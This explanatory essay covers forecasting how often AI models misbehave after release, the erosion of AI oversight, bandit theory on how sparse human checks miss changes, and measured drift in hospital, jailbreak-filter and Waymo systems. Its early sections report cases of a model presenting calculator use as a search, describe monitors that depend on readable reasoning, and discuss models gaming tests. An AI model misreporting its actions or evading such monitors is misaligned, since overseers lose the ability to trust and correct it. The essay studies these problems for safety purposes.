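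The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a simple baseline, which assumes that every rate will stay as it was for the previous model. Deployment Simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Operators need forecasts mainly for categories like these, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

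### If users change with the model

A model's misbehaviour rate depends on the mix of conversations people have with it and on how often it misbehaves in each kind. Deployment Simulation measures how often the new model misbehaves, but takes the mix from the old model's traffic. Suppose the new model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 ordinary chats and 200 of every 100,000 long autonomous tasks. If long tasks are 2% of the old traffic, the forecast is about 14 per 100,000. But if people use the new model for more long tasks because it is better at them, and these become 20% of the traffic, the real rate is 48 per 100,000. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3.5 even though the simulation reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly, and replaying more old conversations wouldn't correct it.

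So far, changes in conversations over time have caused less error than one might expect. Williams and colleagues separated the two sources of error by having GPT-5.4 reply both to old conversations with GPT-5.2 and to new ones with GPT-5.4. The change in conversations alone would have produced errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce.

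Forecasts from much older conversations were worse but still useful. Those based on WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. Some errors were much larger; OpenAI reports in a companion post that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

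This evidence covers ordinary chats with a series of similar models. The check on GPT-5.4 used two weeks of conversations, starting a week after release. Rates typically varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation within a release. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness to a sudden jump in model capabilities. They list new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal habits as reasons a forecast might stop applying.

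For coding agents, the method has to reproduce the original working environment as well as the conversation. The researchers restored each code repository to its state at the time of the original task and used another language model to imitate the results of tool calls. With these aids, a model that tried to tell simulated work from real work chose wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the simulation is a convincing copy of the recent past.

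Checking the forecast after release is an advantage over a threshold that nobody revisits, because the check would reveal a change in users. But if a familiar reply has become harmful for a reason the grader doesn't know about, the forecast and the check will match and both be wrong, because the grader's instructions are the same before and after release. The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

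### Low risk because of limited capability

Developers also publish broader arguments that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July. It cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. This inference works only if the new models resemble the earlier ones in the relevant ways. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger.

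METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this part in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

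An assurance of this kind no longer holds once models become more capable, even if their aims stay the same. Knowing when that happens requires measuring capability, and the measurements are getting less reliable. METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

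Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. If so, the early warning was already due and Anthropic had not declared it.

Some of these assurances come with explicit limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's previous report, from February, applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and not to Claude Mythos Preview. In an earlier pilot, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment would also hold for future models within a specified scope. Limits like these are easy to apply when a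 new model comes out, but they help less when the model stays the same and the safeguards around it stop working. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and revised a past rating for chemical and biological risks as a result. It also notes that the rating for misalignment had gone from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

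How long such a rating stays valid is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI systems might suddenly speed up their own development. Cotra also considers companies' present safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and it is also unclear when such vague claims stop being valid. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing one model when it goes on sale, which would at least limit the age of the evidence.

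### When the means of checking wear out

All these assessments depend on being able to observe what a model does and why. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines how long that will last. Based on interviews with 25 experts, it concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes.

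UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* makes a claim about the future, but it says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor, in a personal comment on the report, describes the present state as "Not great, not terrible". The techniques work because today's models happen to reason in text that people can read, have a limited ability to recognise and game tests, and have internal representations that researchers can partly interpret. Developers did not choose any of these features as a permanent safety standard, and a more efficient design might drop any of them.

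Readable reasoning is the most important example. Monitors currently look for signs of bad intent in the text a model writes while it works on a task, and the graders in Deployment Simulation read this reasoning to detect deception. If models started to reason in internal states instead of in text, one of the strongest sources of evidence would disappear, and monitors would be left with only the models' actions. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant and whether watching actions alone would be enough to prevent harm.

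Taylor and colleagues describe more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, several of which could happen together. They rate how likely each is to happen before AI research becomes fully automated, using "likely" to mean a probability of 55–75%. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

Developers might check every conversation and learn less from each one, whereas at the pharmacy each check is informative but hardly any are left. If a monitor finds no bad intent in a million transcripts, that is good evidence only if models still write down their intentions. The monitor would also raise no alarms if they had stopped. UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the features oversight depends on. Taylor and colleagues therefore want developers to name the features behind each safety claim and forecast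 whether they will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire".

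## What one change costs once checks are rare

When the right answer to a familiar case changes, most of the methods described so far can detect the change only through a new human judgement, so the first consequence is a delay until the next check. The simple arithmetic in the first part below shows how long that delay can be. Its figures are illustrative, not results from the literature.

### Waiting for the next check

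Suppose a person checks the decision at step t with probability 1/t. Over a million steps this comes to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, or about 14 checks. Now suppose the right answers change just after step 100,000. The chance that no check takes place at step s is (s − 1)/s, so the chance of no check from the change until step t is

100,000/100,001 × 100,001/100,002 × … × (t − 1)/t = 100,000/t.

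The probability that no check has happened since the change falls to one half at step 200,000, so the median wait for a check is 100,000 steps, as long as the whole run before the change. One run in ten reaches the millionth step without a check after the change. If the run had no end, a check would come eventually, but the average wait would be infinite.

A checking probability of 1/√t at step t falls more slowly. It gives about 2,000 checks in a million steps, and the average wait for a check after step 100,000 is only about 300 steps. The table also includes a schedule that spaces the same number of checks evenly, and a change that affects only 5% of cases, which a check on any other case can't detect.

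| Chance of a check at step t | Checks in 1,000,000 steps | Median wait if every case is affected | Median wait if 5% are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 14 | 100,000 steps | No useful check in 89% of runs |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | about 220 steps | about 4,400 steps |
| 1/500 | 2,000 | about 350 steps | about 6,900 steps |

A change that affects few cases takes longer to notice, but it doesn't cause fewer mistakes before someone sees one. If a person checks one decision in 500, the system handles an average of 500 affected cases up to the first one checked, however rare those cases are.

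The pharmacist at the invented pharmacy checks all of the first 1,000 requests, half of the next 1,000, and so on, so the rate of checks at step t is about 1,000/t. The multiplier of 1,000 makes the wait for a check much shorter, about 100 requests on average at step 100,000. But the wait still grows in proportion to the system's age, and at step 1,000,000 it is about 1,000 requests. The label rate that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games also falls roughly as 1/t late in training. Halfway through a typical run of 50 million steps, it gives about one new label every 14,000 steps.

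N evenly spaced checks in T steps leave gaps of T/N steps. If each check and each undetected mistake counts as one unit of loss, a single change that affects every case can bring the total loss to N + T/N. This total is lowest when N is √T, which is 1,000 for a million steps. With 14 checks, the designers make 986 fewer checks but risk about 71,000 undetected mistakes instead of 1,000.

### Low regret now, high regret after a change

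*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2011) proves that a similar tradeoff holds for every policy in the multi-armed bandit problem. At each step in this problem, a learner chooses one of K options, called arms, and receives a random reward. It sees only the reward of the arm it chooses, so it must sometimes choose an arm that looks worse to find out whether it is.

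If the arms' average rewards can change, comparing the learner with the best fixed arm is too lenient. Garivier and Moulines therefore use dynamic regret. At each step, they subtract the average reward of the arm the learner chose from that of the best arm at that step, then add up these differences over all T steps. If nothing changes, dynamic regret equals ordinary regret.

Let R be a policy's expected regret when nothing changes. According to the theorem, if one neglected arm becomes the best for a short period at a random time, the expected dynamic regret is at least cT/R, where c depends on the rewards but not on T. Halving R therefore doubles this lower bound.

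Standard upper-confidence methods are among the best policies for an unchanging bandit problem. They play the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the arm gets more plays. Their regret on such a problem grows only as log T, so a brief change can raise their regret to the order of T/log T. This is sublinear, but T/log T is still about 7% of T at a million steps and 3.6% at a trillion. No policy can keep its regret below the order of √T both with and without a change, because the product of the two regrets is at least a constant times T.

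### Why the policy misses the change

The proof compares two worlds that look the same unless the policy plays one particular arm.

1. In the unchanging world, the policy plays some inferior arm N times on average. Each play costs Δ, the gap between this arm and the best one, so N is at most R/Δ.
2. Divide the run into periods of τ steps and pick one at random. In that period only, raise the inferior arm's average reward to δ above that of every other arm.
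3. The policy can notice this only by playing the arm. Until it does, it has no reason to play the arm more often than before, which is about Nτ/T times per period.
4. Each play provides α units of evidence on average, where α is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's old and new rewards. The total is αNτ/T. By a standard inequality (Pinsker's), this evidence can raise the share of the period that the policy spends on the arm by at most √(αNτ/(2T)).
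5. Let τ be 8T/(9αN). The square root is then 2/3, so the policy misses the better arm for about a third of the period or more, and each missed step costs at least δ. The resulting regret is about 8δT/(27αN). Since N is at most R/Δ, this is at least 8δΔ/(27α) times T/R.

The constant in step 5 is smaller than the one in the paper. Garivier and Moulines state 2δΔ/(3α), but the last line of their proof supports only 7δΔ/(24α) over the range the theorem covers. Their 2008 preprint, *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, states 32δΔ/(27α), but the last line of its proof supports only δΔ/(2α). Both versions also overstate by a factor of two the result of choosing the best τ. The corrected 8/27 is accurate when N is small compared with T but large compared with 1/α. These errors don't affect the order T/R.

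Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.4, and the second probability rises to 0.9 for a while. A policy that plays the second arm 100 times in a million steps loses only 10 units of reward if nothing changes. But it can largely miss a period of about 11,800 steps in which that arm is the best, and lose about 1,600 units. If it plays the second arm 1,000 times, it loses 100 units when nothing changes, and the minimum loss from a brief change falls to about 160.

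The theorem averages over periods chosen at random, so the result doesn't depend on an adversary who waits for a gap in the exploration.

### A fast reaction and a slow one

Garivier and Moulines also ran a simulation with 10,000 steps and three arms, whose probabilities of giving a reward of 1 were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. At step 3,000 the third arm's probability rose to 0.9, and at step 5,000 it fell back to 0.4. The standard method, UCB-1, had the lowest regret before the first change and reacted to it very quickly, but took a very long time to return to the first arm after the second change.

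The first reaction was quick because the estimate for the third arm was still uncertain. According to its formula, UCB-1 should have been playing that arm about once every 40 steps at the time, and a few high rewards were enough to make it the arm played most. If the same rise had come at step 3 million, UCB-1 would have been playing the arm only about once every 50,000 steps. Much of the good result is therefore due to the change coming early.

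After the second change, UCB-1 received the lower rewards at every step but averaged them with the earlier, higher ones. By step 5,000 the third arm had an average of about 0.85. Even after 5,000 more plays at 0.4, that average would be about 0.54, still above the first arm's 0.5, so the old rewards could keep the third arm ahead until the end of the run. Old evidence delays Plaut and colleagues' agent in much the same way.

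Two variants that rely less on old rewards lost far less time. One uses only the most recent steps, about 1,200 in this simulation, and the other gives older rewards less weight. If the designers know T and the number of changes, the windowed version's regret is of order √(T log T) for any fixed number of changes. This is much lower than T/log T after a change, but much higher than log T if nothing changes.

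### Exact measurements don't remove the problem

The rewards in these examples are noisy, but *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that better measurements can't solve the whole problem. Even if one play reveals an arm's exact reward, the learner can't detect a later improvement without playing the arm again.

Zhang considers A arms with deterministic rewards, where one of the n = A − 1 inferior arms may improve once at an unknown time. The learner knows the size g of the gap in rewards. If it may lose at most r when nothing changes, its lowest possible worst-case regret when there is a change is, up to a constant factor,

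the smaller of gT and g√(nT) + g²nT/(r + gn).

For two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million steps, this gives the following values, leaving out the constant.

| Regret allowed if nothing changes | Regret if one arm improves |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,200 |
| 10 | about 1,100 |
| 100 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | about 110 |

Each look at the inferior arm adds 0.1 to the loss, so an allowance of 100 permits 1,000 looks, or √T. Extra looks greatly reduce the later loss up to about that number, but achieve little beyond it. The same formula holds if the improvement is temporary.

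Zhang also shows that any single policy that doesn't know how much the world will change must sometimes do worse than policies given a limit on the change in advance. It does worse by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4), which is about 27 for two arms and a million steps, again without the constant.

### From arms to mentor queries

In a bandit problem, exploring reduces reward, so a policy with low regret can explore only rarely. Asking a mentor takes human time but doesn't reduce reward. A limit on queries, rather than low regret, therefore makes a mentor-asking agent slow to notice change. The bandit proof uses the regret R only to limit the number of checks N, so it needs little change when N counts queries instead. The agent can then miss a change for a period of order T/N.

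One answer from a mentor is usually stronger evidence of a change than one reward. If the pharmacist always answers the same case the same way, a single contradictory answer proves that something has changed, while an unusual reward may be due to chance. The delay before the first evidence is then just the wait calculated at the beginning. But a query about an antibiotic gives no information about a new dose limit for another drug, so only queries about affected cases count towards N.

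In another respect, the agent is worse off than a bandit learner. A bandit learner sees the reward of whatever it does, so it gets immediate evidence if its favourite arm gets worse. In the theorem, it misses only improvements in arms it neglects. An agent that learns only from a mentor doesn't see rewards, so it can also fail to notice that a familiar approval has become dangerous.

The period T/N is only a minimum. It is about 31 steps for Plaut and colleagues' agent, which makes 32,000 random queries in a million steps, but the agent takes far longer to act on the answers. The imitator in Cohen and colleagues' travel agency eventually stops asking, so it can miss a change for the rest of the run.

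All these calculations assume that queries are the only way to find out about a change. If the regulator sends out a notice, the wait ends as soon as someone enters it into the system. The calculations therefore apply only to changes that nobody announces or that nobody passes on.

### How slowly checks have to taper

Some schedules that make checks rarer over time still work in a changing world. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) adds rounds of exploration, in which the learner plays every arm once, to a bandit algorithm with a change detector. The frequency of these rounds falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the time since the detector's last alarm, so each alarm restarts the schedule. With K arms, T time steps and M stretches of stationary rewards, the regret is of order √(MKT) apart from logarithmic factors. This is close to the best possible, and the schedule can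 be set without knowing M. In simulations, it generally did better than exploring at a constant rate. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) presents a version that works with any stationary solver and detector.

The restart matters because the learner explores frequently again after each detected change. If the detector misses a change, exploration continues to thin out.

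Wei and Srivastava (2018), in *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems*, get the square root with fixed blocks of exploration, which are closer to scheduled human checks. An earlier algorithm let the gaps between blocks grow exponentially and used all the data collected so far. They point out that it therefore relied on outdated estimates for long periods. Their version uses only the data from the latest block, and its gaps grow as a power of the block's number. If the number of changes doesn't grow with T, the gaps grow linearly.

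With gaps of 100, 200, 300 steps and so on, about 141 blocks fit into a million steps, and the last gap is about 14,000 steps. If the gaps double instead, only 13 fit completely, and the longest is about 410,000 steps. The check rate is about 1/√t when gaps grow linearly and about 1/t when they double.

### Limited feedback when changes continue

A count of changes treats a small drift in rewards the same as a sudden collapse. An alternative is to measure the total amount of change, V, by adding up the largest change in any arm's average reward at each step of the run. The third arm's rise from 0.4 to 0.9 and its return to 0.4 add 0.5 each, so V = 1.

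If the learner sees a reward at every step, its worst-case dynamic regret is at least of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, explain this bound using a world that changes at regular intervals. In each interval, one arm is better than the rest by so little that the learner can barely identify it before another takes its place. They also show that a policy can reach this rate by erasing its data at regular intervals, if the amount of change to expect is known.

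Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, add a limit of B queries. The learner receives a reward at every step but sees it only if it makes a query. They give costly human preference labels as one reason to study this. The best possible dynamic regret, apart from logarithmic factors, is

K^(1/3) × V^(1/3) × T / B^(1/3).

A rough argument shows where the cube root comes from. In an interval of τ steps, the learner can make about Bτ/T queries, so it can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about d = √(KT/(Bτ)). Missing a difference of d at every step adds dT to the regret. If the best arm changes T/τ times by an amount d, then V is about dT/τ. Eliminating τ gives d³ = KV/B, so the regret dT is T × (KV/B)^(1/3).

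For two arms, a million steps and V = 1, this works out as follows. The middle column uses the known rate for an unchanging world, √K × T/√B. Both columns leave out constants and logarithms.

| Queries | Regret if nothing changes | Regret if V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 1,400 | about 12,600 |
| 100,000 | about 4,500 | about 27,000 |
| 10,000 | about 14,000 | about 58,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many queries in an unchanging world but eight times as many in a changing one. Li and Li's algorithm has a proven guarantee only if the query budget B grows faster than T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 here. For smaller budgets, the formula is only a lower bound.

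The number of queries can still be sublinear if V grows more slowly than B, since the average regret per step then goes to zero. But suppose the world changes at a steady pace, so that V is proportional to T. If the number of queries grows more slowly than T, KV eventually catches up with B, and the learner's regret is a constant share of the largest possible regret. If the learner instead queries on a constant share of steps, the average regret still doesn't go to zero, but it stays at a level that depends on the pace of change and the share of steps queried. This is the basic mathematical case for a query floor.

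Li and Li's algorithm spreads its queries almost evenly over the run instead of tapering them, and makes extra ones whenever it falls too far behind that pace. With 100,000 queries in a million steps, gaps of more than about 3,200 steps are unlikely in the proof. When its tests detect a change, the algorithm starts a new phase. The designers have to fix both the run length T and the query budget B in advance, and Li and Li acknowledge that real feedback may not follow a set budget.

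### When the learner can't afford to follow

Detecting a change is no use if the system can't respond to it. *When Is Tracking Affordable?* (Patel, 2026) studies a learner that can move only a limited distance in total. At each step the learner picks a point, and it loses more the further that point is from the best one, which moves over time. Let P be the total distance the best point travels, S the total distance the learner may travel, and D the width of the range the learner picks from.

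If S is below a small constant times P, some sequence of changes makes the dynamic regret of every such learner grow linearly with T. In that sequence, the best point jumps back and forth between the two ends of the range, and the learner knows every jump in advance but can't follow them all. The regret can be sublinear if S is much larger than D + P and P grows more slowly than T.

Suppose a dose limit jumps between 20 and 40 mg ten times, for a total movement P of 200 mg. If the operator's approvals let the system's limit move by a total S of only 50 mg, it can fully follow just two jumps, even if pharmacists report every one immediately. In Patel's experiments, a learner that used its movement almost as well as possible had a regret of about ½(1 − S/P) times the maximum, which would be 37.5% in this example. The loss disappeared only when S reached P. On five real series, including share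 prices and New York temperatures, regret also fell sharply when S was near P.

Patel's budget counts how far corrections move a model, but retraining or recertifying the model may cost as much for a small correction as for a large one. Operators therefore can't use the result to work out how many updates to plan. It does show that extra checks can't compensate for being unable to change a system often enough.

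## Changes in the environment: what has been measured

The harm done by a late check depends on how often the world changes and how much a system's performance drops when it does. Neither number can be derived from a theorem, so researchers usually estimate them by testing a fixed model on later data. Their results range from no measurable drop over several years to a collapse within an afternoon.

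### A health risk score before and during the pandemic

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) scores each of its more than five million primary care patients on their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the original formula to recalculate the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked what had happened to the patients by the following March. The study covered 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans.

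The study found no significant decline from 2016 to 2018. Over the whole period, however, the share of patients flagged as high-risk who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. The AUC, the most common summary of such a model's performance, stayed stable. It is the probability that a patient who has the outcome scores higher than one who doesn't.

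The two results are compatible, because "high-risk" here means the top tenth of patients, however healthy the whole population is. The share of all patients who had the outcome fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If the model ranked patients as well as before, that drop alone would lower the 18.3% to about 14.5%.

Kolla and colleagues found large changes in the model's inputs, mostly in the last year, such as fewer office visits and more telehealth. But retraining the model without the shifted inputs didn't reduce its decline. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, while the actual rate fell by a fifth. This suggests that similar records now went with fewer bad outcomes, although the researchers did not measure that relationship directly.

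The timing only partly fits the obvious explanation, the pandemic. The largest fall in the outcome rate, from 3.89% to 3.13%, was for the scores of December 2019. The 90-day window for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only just reached most American hospitals. Kolla and colleagues list other things that can change such a rate, including better data and new diagnostic criteria.

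The VA also uses the score in a quality measure, the share of high-risk patients who receive palliative care. That share was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, so it did not reveal the problem. But among the high-risk patients who received this care, the share of false alarms rose from 61% to 69%. The researchers began their analysis in January 2023, almost three years after the decline started, and published it in August 2025. They used only one score per patient per year, so they can't say how quickly the decline happened, and they did not measure whether it harmed anyone.

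### Four hospital systems that nobody updated

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use in that time.

| System | AUC in validation | AUC from month 6 | Calibration slope in validation | Calibration slope from month 6 | Time until the outcome is known |
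|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. By the later period, when the sepsis system predicted a risk of 50%, the real risk was about 40%, according to the fitted correction. Calibration got worse sooner than ranking, which the AUC measures. In the first three months, the average slope fell by 0.08 and the AUC by only 0.01. Hospitals that act when a predicted risk passes a fixed threshold need accurate probabilities, so they would have noticed the problem late if they had relied on the AUC.

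Missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in all four systems, while changes in patient demographics showed no clear association in any. In the two acute care systems, the missing items were mostly recent vital signs, unfinished notes and pending laboratory results. An increase in blank fields is an input change, but the meaning of a blank can also change. For example, if doctors used to skip a blood test when a patient looked well, and the field is now blank because the laboratory is slow, the same record belongs to a sicker patient. This is an answer change.

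Operators can count blank fields immediately, without waiting weeks for outcomes. Kopanitsa found that such signals appeared before or alongside the decline. Counting blank fields would not reveal a new dose limit at the invented pharmacy, because the change would not leave any more fields blank.

The study shows associations in four systems, not causes. It left out systems whose operators retrained them often, which may well have done better. Part of the first drop could come from moving a model from prepared to live data rather than from a change in the hospital. The further decline after month six is better evidence that the passage of time affects performance.

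The Epic Sepsis Model, an older and better-known case, shows why these two explanations need separating. Kopanitsa cites outside evaluations that found it ranked patients poorly and was badly calibrated, even though many hospitals had adopted it. A model can perform badly in a new hospital from the first day, so those results are weak evidence of decline over time. Kolla and colleagues describe a clearer effect of time, in which a widely used sepsis algorithm produced more alerts early in the pandemic and probably disrupted care.

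Kolla and colleagues found the declines by examining old records, as did Kopanitsa. It is often unclear who should notice such a decline as it happens. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds that many recommend monitoring after deployment but seldom specify how often to check, what result should trigger action, or who is responsible. One review it covers found that only 24% of frameworks for introducing clinical AI dealt with improvement after deployment.

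### A safety filter tested on later attacks

Chatbot developers use filters to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on the first month of a ten-month dataset from 2023. The full dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. The filter missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At the dataset's average of 390 jailbreaks a month, that is an increase from about one missed jailbreak a month to about 21. The starting rate is imprecise because it rests on so few misses, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

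An operator might not notice such a decline, because the filter records a missed attack the same way it records a harmless request. Piet and colleagues could count the misses because they had checked the labels themselves.

They also found a remedy that needs no new human labels. Every week they had the filter label the latest requests, then retrained it with those labels added to its training data. With the filter set to block one harmless request in a thousand, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% and worked as well as having people label everything. New attacks mostly resembled recent ones, so the filter detected them and learned their new features before the next variation appeared.

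This is strong evidence against the idea that every change needs a human check, but it applies only to changes in the inputs. Piet and colleagues assume that the right label for a given prompt never changes. If the developer decided to prohibit a kind of request that was previously harmless, the filter would keep labelling it harmless and would train itself on that label every week.

The method handles input change only if it is gradual, and it can fail against completely new kinds of attack. To catch those, the researchers built a second detector that tests whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks other harmful requests. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the filter or adapt to it. Many of the dated attacks were drawn at random from an archived website, weighted by users' votes, so the 5.5% is only a rough guide to the decline to expect in real traffic.

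### Tests that split data by date

A more general way to measure decline is to train a model on data up to some date and test it on later data. Whether this is the right test depends on the use. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same bank records. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so she can test on a random held-out sample, which is exchangeable with the rest. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, and a random sample would make his model look better than it will be on new transactions.

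*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) tested models on three collections split by date. In one, 21 image models classified American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 by sex. The best convolutional networks, which combine small local features, were about 93% accurate on the period covered by their training data and 79% accurate on later years. The accuracy of a small network with no built-in assumptions about image layout fell less, from 69% to 62%.

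Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model most accurate are also the first to go out of date. This is true if the loss is measured in percentage points, but not if it is measured as a share of each model's advantage over guessing, which gives 50% on this task. The convolutional networks lost about a third of that advantage, and the small network lost slightly more. The convolutional networks were still far ahead on average over the later years, and their lead disappeared only over the longest gaps, when every model was close to guessing, so an operator who chose the steadier model would usually get more errors.

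Hairstyles, clothes and image quality all changed over the century, which changed the inputs. For any model that relies on hair length, the correct answer for a given input also changed, because long hair did not always indicate the same sex. The test measures both effects together.

Models built on a frozen pretrained encoder, a network that turns images or text into numbers and isn't trained further, lost 8 to 10 points on the portraits. On scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025, most models lost only about three points. But the encoders had been trained on recent material, so a classifier trained only on portraits up to 1950 could still benefit from an encoder that had learned from much later pictures. Holzinger and Colletti similarly attribute the small loss on abstracts to the encoder having already learned the vocabulary. In deployment, an encoder can't have been trained on data that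 doesn't exist yet, so these figures probably understate the loss there.

Larger or newer models do not reliably lose less performance over time. In three of the model families that Holzinger and Colletti trained on portraits, the smallest version lost less than the larger ones. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which studies legal questions whose answers change with the law, cites a test in which newer language models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about later events. The encoder DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model on product reviews but one of the two least steady on abstracts, so steadiness depends on the task as well as the model.

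Date-split tests can also exaggerate how common decline is. *Wild-Time* (2022), a widely used set of such tests, includes only data on which performance dropped substantially over time. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) adds that the usual scores don't show whether a model has gone out of date or the later data is harder. Because researchers have every later label from the start, these tests measure the size of a decline but not how long an operator would take to notice it.

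Some models predict new data about as well as old data. *RegimeFormer* (2026) presents a model that predicts the effects of changes to proteins, and tests a frozen version on laboratory results released later. The average correlation between the model's rankings and the measured ones changed by −0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.007), although it rose or fell by more in individual experiments. New proteins change the model's inputs, but the effect of a mutation doesn't depend on the year it is measured. A guarantee based on past data is much more likely to last where nature fixes the right answer than where a regulator, a hospital's habits or an attacker can change it.

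### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests led to a backlog.

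According to a later filing by Waymo (2026) with California's utilities regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and replies slowed, so some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark lights, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

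Workers had to retrieve the remaining Waymo cars by hand. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, puts the number at 63 or more. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation.

The city noticed the problem quickly but had trouble reaching Waymo. The head of its emergency department told a hearing that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account of several quiet hours. Her staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. The blackout had therefore overloaded both the cars' own line for help and the hotline for reporting problems with them.

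This was mainly an input change. Dark traffic lights became common, but the right way to cross a junction with a dark light stayed the same. The cars roughly followed the theory of asking a mentor, requesting confirmation in uncertain cases and waiting for an answer. Waymo says it introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The checks became a problem when the fleet and the outage were both much larger.

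Waymo's remote workers were not in a position to spot the pattern early. *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer requests from cars and don't monitor the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

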